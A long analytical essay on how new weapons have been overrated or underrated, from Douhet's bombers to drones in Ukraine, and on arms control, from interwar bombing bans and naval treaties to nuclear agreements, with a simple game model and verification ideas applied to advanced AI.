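In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet calculated what a fleet of bombers could do to a city. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosives, incendiaries and poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has 100 times that area, so destroying it would take 10 tons, or 20 tons including the bomb casings, which ten aircraft could carry. With 1,000 bombers, half of them flying on any given day, a country could destroy 50 such areas a day. The fleet would cost about as much as one battleship. Douhet expected civilians to give in long before their cities were destroyed. He thought that workers would scatter after seeing a single machine shop destroyed, and that a country that lost control of the air would have to accept whatever terms the winner dictated.

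Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, enough by Douhet's arithmetic to flatten about 26,500 square kilometres, some thirty times the area of Berlin. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team of civilians and servicemen, followed the armies into Germany to find out what the bombs had done. Its summary of September 1945, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), contradicts Douhet on the main point. British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had little effect on German war production, which kept rising. Most factories stood on the edges of towns, and output in bombed cities largely recovered within weeks. The raids did make Germans lose faith in victory and in their leaders, but they lived in a police state and kept going to work.

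The survey team nevertheless judged Allied air power "decisive" in western Europe, a verdict that covered much more than the burning of cities. Aircraft helped defeat the U-boats, made the invasion of France possible, and from September 1944 wrecked the German transport system. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 that August to 214,000 in early March 1945, and much of German industry ran out of coal.

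Douhet was therefore right that aircraft would become indispensable, but wrong about how they would win and how fast. In his defense, nobody dropped the poison gas his plan relied on. The armed forces as a whole should not be blamed for his mistake either, because although some British and American airmen believed that bombing alone could force Germany to surrender, the Allied plan was always to invade.

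### Counting trucks in Laos

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, took up a plan by university scientists to detect North Vietnamese supply trucks electronically. His senior commanders opposed it. Aircraft eventually planted some 20,000 microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Other crews were seeding clouds over the same area. A relay aircraft passed the signals from the detectors to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts worked out each convoy's speed and direction so that bombers could meet it. Many officers became enthusiastic once the system was running. One boasted in 1971 that the air force had wired the trail "like a drugstore pinball machine", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). General William Westmoreland, who had doubted the plan early on, predicted in 1969 that armies would soon use computers to find, track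 and target an enemy almost instantly.

The air force reported destroying or damaging 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The last figure far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam owned.

Intelligence analysts had discounted such figures for years. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967) explained that pilots often could not tell whether they had destroyed a truck, that two crews might report the same one, and that the North Vietnamese repaired some of the wrecks. Analysts therefore counted as lost only 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged, which reduced 729 claims for November 1967 to about 450 trucks. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) put losses in the dry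 season of 1969–70 at 24 trucks a day, or about 5,000 over seven months. That was half the air force's total, though the report warned that all such figures had wide margins of error.

The air force historian Eduard Mark has since partly defended the claims, because they roughly match the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. But North Vietnam was also gathering trucks for its invasion of the South in March 1972, so the match proves little. The invasion was a better test. North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected, because the sensors covered only the roads that the Americans knew about.

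The sensors had done much better in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged American base, where even marines who disliked McNamara's project found them very effective. The sensors there had to cover the approaches to one base, rather than a hidden network of roads that was growing by a mile or two a day.

### The lessons of 1991

Forecasters made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), every published prediction of the American-led coalition's casualties was too high, most by more than a factor of ten. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 in under six weeks. Many analysts then concluded that precision weapons and computers had brought about a "revolution in military affairs", and that the struggle for information would now matter more than tank battles.

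Biddle, an American political scientist, argues that they misread the war. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of these belonged to units that fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The newest American tanks don't explain the low losses either, because the marines mostly used a 1960s model without heat-sensing sights and lost fewer tanks than the army.

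Biddle argues that new weapons and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) mentions very poorly prepared defensive positions among those mistakes. At 73 Easting, an American unit with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle thinks that against a competent defender the coalition's losses would probably have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts. But he thinks the coalition could not have exploited the same mistakes with so few losses using older weapons, since many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without suffering such one-sided defeats.

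Part of this case depends on computer simulations of a single battle, and Biddle concedes that simulations are not reality. Later events mostly support him. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents who were harder to find than to kill. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, on which the army had spent about $18 billion. The programme relied on better information to protect lighter vehicles. However, precision weapons did become standard in every major air force.

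### Drones after Nagorno-Karabakh

In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed around 60 air defence systems in the opening phase, and videos of the strikes spread around the world. Commentators called the drones a "magic bullet", and a German military institute concluded that Germany's forces would hardly have stood a chance against them.

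*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) points out that other armies had shot down some of the same drone models in Libya and Syria. Armenia's air defenses were mostly Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, many of which could not track small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them over the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their own positions. The drones became less effective later in the war, when Armenia brought in a modern Russian jamming system.

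The war in Ukraine has shown that Calcara and colleagues were right about the drones they studied, which weigh more than 600 kilograms, and that the enthusiasts of 2020 had overrated them. Ukraine's Turkish-made drones had some striking successes in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* barely covers small drones, however. A footnote excludes the commercial models that militant groups used in Syria, on the grounds that their short range and light payloads suited them only to ambushes and terror-like attacks. Within a few years, small, cheap drones, to which the sceptics had paid too little attention, were making most of the strikes on the Ukrainian front.

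People still disagree about what the success of small drones shows. War on the Rocks' *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver* suggests that they may dominate because armies have become bad at manoeuvre and at combining tanks, infantry and artillery. In both this explanation and Biddle's account of 1991, a new weapon looks strongest against an army that is fighting badly in other ways.

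### Weapons that officers underrated

In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in which a small country starves Britain into surrender with a handful of submarines. The magazine asked several admirals about it, and most thought it far-fetched. One did not believe that a civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and British leaders feared losing the war. The admirals had misjudged what an enemy would be willing to do more than what a submarine could do. Submarines still did not win the war for Germany, because the Allies began to sail merchant ships in escorted convoys and losses fell.

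Machine guns had proved effective before 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed about 10,000 men and lost fewer than 50. Yet in 1914 a British battalion of around 1,000 soldiers had only two machine guns, compared with more than 30 by 1918. The historian John Ellis argues in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975) that European officers regarded it as a weapon for colonial wars and did not expect it to matter much against troops like their own.

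Most admirals between the world wars saw aircraft carriers as scouts for their battleships. Douhet correctly predicted in 1921 that a battleship would lose a fight with aircraft. In December 1941 Japanese carriers crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor, and three days later land-based Japanese bombers sank two large British warships at sea.

Nuclear weapons are the most important exception to the sceptics' argument. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told him in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke as an expert in explosives. By an official American estimate, matching the damage that one aircraft did at Hiroshima would have taken about 220 heavy bombers with ordinary bombs. Within a year, the strategist Bernard Brodie saw that nuclear weapons had changed the purpose of armed forces from winning a great war to preventing one.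 They also made Douhet's vision largely true, though by means he could not have known about. A few aircraft could now destroy a country's cities in a day, as he had said 24 years earlier.

### Why the forecasts fail

Enthusiasts tend to judge a new weapon against the enemy's current methods, but the enemy adapts once the weapon appears. During fighting in the Syrian province of Idlib in 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones and then struck them with drones and artillery. When the Syrians stopped using phones and wrote messages on paper, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage, according to Calcara and colleagues. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Adaptation has limits, though. German industry hid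 some factories and moved others underground, but the survey team found that scattering production made it more dependent on the railways, which the Allies then bombed.

New weapons also disappoint when armed forces buy them without changing how their own organisations work. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to learn how to fight with carriers. The US Navy practised in large exercises for two decades, and from 1926 the law required its carrier commanders to have aviation training. A navy that bought the same ships but kept its aviators in junior posts would have gained much less.

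Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, were those that spread them through many industries, even if another country led in the science. This took decades and required many ordinary engineers. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines. A new technology may therefore disappoint at first simply because the organisation using it has not yet adapted.

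A weapon's first wars can be especially misleading, because strong countries often try it out on weak ones. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller concluded that Iraq's army in 1991 was far smaller than American officials maintained, and that its commanders had given very little thought to strategy or tactics. Armenia's air defences were similarly unprepared for drones. But easy victories can also lead people to underrate a weapon. After Omdurman, European officers attributed too much of the victory to the enemy's weakness and too little to the guns.

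### What the cases can and cannot show

There is no reliable figure for how often armed forces have overrated new technologies, because anyone can produce the rate they want by choosing the cases. Including airships, which disappointed, would raise the rate, while including radar, which exceeded expectations, would lower it. Many technologies were also overrated for one use and underrated for another. Douhet, for example, overrated the bomber as a threat to cities, while admirals underrated aircraft as a threat to ships.

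A proper base rate would have to start from predictions, not famous outcomes. Researchers could collect every forecast in the military journals of a given decade, decide in advance what would count as success, and check the results twenty years later. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti came close in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They scored predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found them fairly accurate, especially those about gathering and processing information. This is evidence against the idea that military forecasters usually overrate new technologies. However, they mainly checked whether a technology had arrived and could do what people expected, which is easier to predict than whether it would decide a war.

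Bombers, submarines, machine guns, aircraft carriers, precision weapons and drones all became important, but none won a major war alone or gave its owner lasting dominance. Even the atomic bomb did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union during the four years when only the Americans had it. A prediction that a new weapon will matter a great deal may well be right, but the weapon probably won't bring quick victory by itself. The true share of new weapons that prove decisive is probably even lower than these famous cases suggest, because historians write much less about inventions that failed.

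### How far the pattern applies to AI

The usual reasons new weapons disappoint also apply to drones with machine vision and to targeting software. Armies must reorganise to use them, enemies adapt to them, and the forces that used them in Gaza and Iran faced opponents who were much weaker in the air. It would fit the pattern if they became standard equipment on all sides without deciding wars.

But AI is improving unusually fast, so a poor result is weaker evidence about its future than it would be for most weapons. Westmoreland's prediction looked foolish when the tanks came down the trail in 1972. Near the front in Ukraine, drones now find and hit many vehicles within minutes of their departure. Westmoreland was wrong about the timing, but that failure did not prove that the idea would never work.

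AI also differs from carriers and nuclear weapons because civilian companies pay for most of the research and train many of the specialists, which lowers the financial barrier that Horowitz describes. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because most offices already have the computers and networks they need to use it. An army that buys commercial software still has to decide who may act on its advice and who answers for its mistakes. Civilian spread also makes it easier for rivals and armed groups to get similar tools, so AI could change war greatly without giving any country a lasting lead.

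AI could also weaken the link between skill and technology on which Biddle's argument depends. In 1991 advanced weapons benefited the side with better-trained troops. Guidance software in Ukraine partly replaces a pilot's skill, and a more capable system might replace some of a staff officer's. A poorly trained army could then gain more from AI than from earlier weapons. The gain would be limited, because tired soldiers would still have to dig positions and post lookouts.

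The past offers very little guidance about advanced AI. An analyst in 1938 who studied every explosive in history would have found steady but modest improvement, and could reasonably have concluded that no single bomb would ever destroy a city. Seven years later, an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. One such exception does not make it likely that AI will provide a decisive strategic advantage, but it does mean that a list of overrated weapons cannot rule it out.

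### Overrated weapons and arms races

Governments risk losing a war if they underrate a weapon, but usually lose only money if they overrate it, so cautious leaders will tend to buy it even if they doubt the claims made for it. Their rivals see the purchases but not the doubts, and buy more in turn. Two countries that both overrate a weapon can compete for decades without learning their mistake, whereas an army that underrates one finds out in battle.

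A disputed idea can also spread from one country to another. The Diplomat reports that the main lesson the Chinese armed forces drew from the Gulf War was that their services needed to fight jointly. That lesson rested on American analysts' claim that the war had revealed a revolution in military affairs. Biddle had challenged this claim by 1996, but it still shaped China's military plans.

Fear of the bomber had a similar effect in the 1930s. British officials expected German bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. It actually killed roughly 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years. As the American survey team later found, the German air force existed mainly to support the army's rapid advances, and its leaders had put little emphasis on destroying an enemy's economy. But Britain built its own bomber fleet to deter the attack it feared, and during the war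 it devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its military production to its air forces. This exaggerated fear also led governments to try to outlaw bombing.

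## Can states limit a weapon that they believe to be decisive?

Britain feared the bomber, so it built bombers of its own and also tried to persuade all states to give them up. The argument about AI ends with the claim that states will not limit a weapon they consider decisive. The best tests of that claim are Britain's proposals for a ban, the naval treaties of the same period and the nuclear treaties that followed.

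### Britain and the bomber

In 1899 Britain refused to join the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Lord Wolseley, who commanded the army, thought better weapons could make up for a shortage of men, and he wanted the forces to explore bombing from the air. By 1907 the government feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, so it supported renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed the renewal.

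This reversal is one of the main cases in Percy and Renic's *A matter of time* (2025), an article in *International Affairs* about weapons that states tried to regulate early. They argue that a weapon's military utility is neither fixed nor always an obstacle to regulation. Different states value the same weapon differently, and a state that expects to suffer from it may support a ban because the weapon looks so useful. Britain's behaviour in 1907 fits this well. But its support achieved little, since the countries that expected to gain from aircraft could stay out of the ban. Percy and Renic accept that a ban has the best chance when a weapon seems of little use and offends existing moral rules.

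Britain's later proposals were less consistent. At the World Disarmament Conference in 1932, the United States proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft, but some delegates objected that a country could still use its civil aircraft as bombers. That July, according to Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament, the British government said it relied on aircraft more than any other power to "police and control undeveloped regions". In May 1933 it proposed a complete ban on bombing, except for police purposes in outlying regions. Press Association's *Aerial Bombing* reports that the plan passed its first reading, but that delegates objected strongly to the exception and sarcastically described bombing as a fruit of civilisation that only remote regions would enjoy.

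The conference's president took a similar plan to the French foreign minister in 1934. The minister was not impressed. France, as Time magazine pointed out, had bombers that could reach Berlin or Rome in less than four hours. Britain had wanted to outlaw the bombing it feared, except for the kind it used itself, but France did not want to give up either.

States did show restraint for a while without a treaty. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, since Poland could hardly retaliate, but for almost a year Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities. On 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then turned to bombing British cities.

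CNAS attributes the failure to limit the bombing of cities to the kind of rule as much as to the value of bombing. Both air forces were free to attack factories and railways in or near cities, so one navigation error was enough to break the limit. The rule against gas had no such grey area. The rules for submarines were also hard to follow. Several treaties required submarines to warn merchant ships and see to the crew's safety before sinking them, but a submarine had to surface to do this, which gave up its only protection. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

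Percy and Renic think that even failed rules are worth having, because later negotiators can build on them. Lawyers drafted rules on air warfare in 1923. Governments never adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them in the 1930s, and in 1977 states agreed on detailed rules for attacking targets on land. By then, bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Slow trial and error is a poor way to control a weapon whose first large-scale use might do irreversible harm.

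### The battleship treaties

In 1914 admirals and politicians regarded battleships as the core of national power. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more. On 12 November that year, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop, and he named existing ships to scrap.

Five countries signed a treaty the following February, and the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives its terms. The treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Navies had six months to disable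 most of the surplus ships and another year to finish scrapping them.

A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute explains why governments agreed to the treaty. The First World War had left them short of money and had raised doubts about battleships, since submarines had done more damage to Britain than the German battle fleet had. President Harding could also credibly threaten a naval race, and he told Hughes to talk sweetly at first and make that threat if the others refused. Most admirals still believed in the battleship and thought the treaty had put their countries at risk, but the politicians overruled them.

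Japan was the hardest to satisfy. Its naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and the treaty gave them 60. Japan accepted the lower figure because the United States and Britain agreed in return not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. Without strong bases on the way, an American fleet would reach Japanese waters weaker, so the smaller Japanese fleet would have a better chance of beating it.

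The treaty provided for no inspectors. Countries had to report the size of each replacement ship and the date they began it, and foreign governments could presumably see whether a shipyard was building a battleship. A battleship would take years to finish, which gave a rival time to start one too.

The limits on battleships held for 14 years, although competition shifted to cruisers, which the first treaty had not limited in number. Negotiators failed to agree on cruisers in Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. The London deal angered Japanese naval officers. Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had pushed it through, was shot that November and later died, and opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. Japan demanded equality with the two larger fleets, and its delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936. The existing limits expired at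 the end of that year.

The interwar naval treaties are the clearest case of states limiting a weapon that their navies thought decisive. They limited the number of battleships but let every party keep a battle fleet, and the two strongest navies remained the strongest. The Washington Treaty also let each country convert two ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. The two that Japan converted, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

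### Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to New START

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which it alone possessed and thought decisive. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Once these controls worked, the United States would destroy its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of violators.

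The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed afterwards. It was already working on its own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors across its territory. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Neither side trusted the other enough to accept the dangers of the transition. The plan won ten votes to none in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

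Later agreements asked for less and achieved more.

| Agreement | What it limited | What the nuclear powers kept | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | In force, though France and China stayed out and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of five recognised powers | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
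| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Two small defended sites each, later one | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft | The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | The weapons themselves | Never entered into force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
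| New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range weapons | Up to 1,550 deployed warheads each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty's term ended in February 2026 |

The superpowers could accept these limits on numbers because nuclear weapons are decisive as a class, while one more warhead usually is not. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and they could give up most of those and still destroy each other. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, but both countries could hit the same targets with other missiles.

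Arsenal limits are a poor guide to advanced AI because people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think it will go to whoever is ahead, so they value the last step forward most. The ABM Treaty is a closer parallel. A missile shield that worked would have let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, and both superpowers agreed not to build one across their territory. They found this easier because they doubted that a shield would work, and because an enemy could overwhelm it by building more missiles. Still, they gave up the attempt before anyone knew how well a shield could work. The United States left the treaty when it began to worry about missiles from North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind. Russia likewise complained that the INF Treaty did not restrict China.

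States have less often renounced such weapons outright. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never had a bomb to give up, and several of those best able to build one, such as Japan and West Germany, could rely on American protection. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when the threats that had led it to build them were fading, but no great power has given up its nuclear arsenal.

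### A game of building and holding back

A simple game helps to explain when restraint can last. The game is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Two states each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. If neither builds, both score 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead, and each loses 2 from racing. If either or both build, there is also a chance, *q*, of a disaster in which each state loses 100, for example because nobody can control the system. This risk adds an average loss of 100 × *q* for each state.

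| Outcome for one state | Score | If *q* is 5% | If *q* is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 10 − 100*q* | 5 | −5 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 − 100*q* | −15 | −25 |
| Both build | −2 − 100*q* | −7 | −17 |

Suppose that both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If the rival holds back, building scores 5 and holding back scores 0. If the rival builds, building scores −7 and holding back scores −15. Building is better in both cases, so both states build and end up with −7, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. The racing game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe has the same structure, which holds here even though both governments recognise a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

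If the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, its expected cost exceeds the 10 points a state gains by building alone. A state then does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but it should still build if its rival builds, because the rival has already created the danger and a state that stays out also loses the race. Two cautious governments could therefore still race because each expects the other to. At 15 per cent, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 62 per cent likely to do the same. A treaty can help just by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

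If *q* is 5 per cent, a promise is not enough, because a state that cheats can still expect to gain 5. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, and that the other state can then cancel the gain of 10, though the dangerous work has already begun. Cheating is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 5 on average, which is below zero when *p* is more than one half. The more dangerous the states think the technology is, the less reliable the inspectors have to be. The required detection rate is 80 per cent if *q* is 2 per cent, but only 20 per cent if *q* is 8 per cent. With no shared danger, inspection would have to be practically perfect. Inspection under the battleship treaties came close to this, because a battleship was very hard to hide in a shipyard.

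If inspectors stop the work before it becomes dangerous, a state caught cheating loses nothing, so it always has a reason to try. Even an agreement with good inspectors would therefore need a penalty. If that penalty were 5, catching more than half of the cheats would again be enough to deter cheating.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- It assumes that both governments agree on the size of the danger. In reality, one might think it trivial.
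- It treats the two states as equals. A leader gives up more by stopping than a follower does, as Japan's struggle over its ratio shows from the other side.
- It assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a second project raised the chance of disaster by more than 8 percentage points, holding back would be the best reply even to a rival that was building.
- It ignores the civilian benefits of AI, which states would lose by holding back, and the private companies and other countries that might build without either government's consent.
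- The states play only once. Real governments can punish a cheat later, which usually makes cooperation easier, but a country that had won a decisive advantage might not have to worry about later.

### Checking a limit on advanced AI

The chance that inspectors would catch a state building a forbidden AI system depends partly on engineering. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked for an answer in the history of nuclear inspections. The strongest verification system in each of three fields (non-proliferation, limits on arsenals and test bans) has had no known major failure. About 300 sensor stations monitor for nuclear tests, including by sampling the air for traces of them. Under the later arms treaties, the United States and Russia told each other where their weapons were and checked the lists with satellites and site visits.

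Weaker inspection systems have failed. International inspectors once concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at sites it had not declared. Governments then gave the inspectors much stronger powers. Baker counts only a few known attempts to cheat under the best systems, and some violations may have gone undetected, so the systems' perfect record is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it seems.

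For AI, Baker would start with the specialised chips that developers use by the thousand to train the largest models. States might agree, for example, to stop training a model once it became too good at breaking into computers, or to require an independent auditor's approval before any very large training run. To check compliance, states would declare their big data centres, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were where they should be and that nobody had tampered with them. Mechanisms on the chips would provide evidence of what the chips had computed. In a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer must later produce a record of the training that matches the fingerprints, and inspectors can rerun small parts of the training to check whether the record is genuine.

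Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states overcame with nuclear weapons. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing company or military secrets. Governments could meanwhile set up a small, incomplete inspection system and expand it later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. By rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less if the rules covered only the largest projects.

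That proviso is a serious weakness. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a limit based on computing power would have to keep falling and would eventually cover far more computers than inspectors could visit. CNAS found that early bans last better when they concern a weapon's purpose, as with lasers intended to blind, than when they depend on technical details that may change. But inspectors cannot see what a government intends to do with a model, so negotiators would have to choose between a more lasting rule about purpose and a limit that inspectors could check by counting chips. A limit on computing would at least avoid much of the argument over which software counts as AI.

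In the game, the other state must also cancel the gain from cheating, not just detect it. A navy that discovered an illegal battleship had years to respond. A training run may take only months, and the finished model is a file that people can copy and hide. Inspectors would probably have to find a violation during training, because afterwards they might not be able to take the model away.

Few countries can currently assemble enough advanced chips to train the most capable models, so an agreement between the United States and China might achieve a good deal at first, but the terms would be hard to settle. A freeze would favour whichever country was ahead, and the other would want compensation, much as Japan did in 1922. The Baruch Plan failed partly over who had to disarm before the controls were in place, and the same dispute would arise if the leading country insisted on keeping its best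 models until inspections were working.

### Sabotage instead of inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop a bid for dominance by sabotaging it, even without a treaty. In the game, sabotage works much like inspection because it cancels the gain from building alone. At a danger of 5 per cent, a state would hold back if it expected sabotage to cancel its gain more than half the time. The main appeal of sabotage is that neither side has to trust the other.

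But the threat of sabotage works only if the rival would carry it out. Suppose sabotage came early enough to remove the danger as well as the gain. If the rival joined the race instead, it would score −7, so it would prefer sabotage only if the harm to itself, including the risk of starting a war, was below 7. That harm could be enormous if the other state had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China tested a bomb in October 1964.

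Attacks on weaker countries have been more common but have not always worked. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme, which inspectors later failed to find. A government that feared sabotage of its AI projects could likewise spread its chips among many sites or bury them. That would make its work harder to destroy and its progress harder for rivals to monitor.

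A state might also attack a harmless data centre by mistake. Data centres that train a dangerous model look much like those that run a search engine, and a government that feared losing the race might strike on weak evidence. Hidden cyberattacks are less likely than missiles to start a war, but they may only delay a project, and they will not deter anyone who blames the failure on a software fault. Inspections would reduce these risks by showing which data centres were harmless. The threat of sabotage is therefore more credible if it is used to enforce an agreement against a state that has expelled its inspectors than if it replaces an agreement altogether.

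## Did nuclear winter research change military views of nuclear weapons?

In the game of building and holding back, two cautious states can both stop once each believes that the danger to itself outweighs anything it could win. In late 1983, five American scientists gave the nuclear powers a reason to believe this. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the world, so a country that launched a large nuclear attack might starve even if nobody fired back. The response to their work on "nuclear winter" is probably the best historical test of whether learning more about a weapon's dangers makes the governments that own it value it less.

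### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can set fire to buildings kilometres away. The blast that follows starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and damaging machinery. If enough fires merge, they can form a firestorm, in which hot smoke rises and air rushes in from every side. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, lists the usual conditions for a firestorm: about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn.

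These fires produce soot, tiny particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight. Its effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes out most smoke within a week or so. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. Soot can also lift itself by warming in the sun and heating the air around it. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, scientists observed smoke rising this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March.

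High-altitude soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines. Even a small drop in temperature can ruin a harvest. The astronomer Carl Sagan noted in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the eruption of the volcano Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet severe frosts made 1816 "the year without a summer" in Europe and America. People far from the war could starve too, because many countries import their food and exporters would probably keep what they had.

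To estimate the soot, researchers multiply the area that burns by the fuel on each square metre, the share of the fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. The calculation for city centres in the original 1983 study went roughly as follows:

- Fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of city centres, with 100 kilograms of fuel on each square metre. That makes 1.2 billion tonnes of fuel, and all of it burns.
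- About 1.1 per cent of the fuel becomes smoke that escapes the first rain, which gives some 13 million tonnes.
- About 30 per cent of the smoke is black carbon, which gives 4 million tonnes.

Suburbs and burning fuel stores raised the urban total to about 46 million tonnes of black carbon, but only about 3.5 million tonnes, or 8 per cent, reached the stratosphere. The soot estimate is the product of four factors, so halving each one cuts it to a sixteenth, which accounts for much of the later disagreement.

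### An attack that destroys the attacker

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the study, *Nuclear winter*, in *Science* in December 1983. The group, known by its initials as TTAPS, applied models of volcanic dust to several dozen imaginary wars. In the main case, 10,400 explosions had a combined force of 5,000 megatons, or 5 billion tonnes of TNT. Wars of about this size could cut average daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even a war that used less than 1 per cent of the world's nuclear explosive power could cause a severe chill if it burned the centres of 100 cities.

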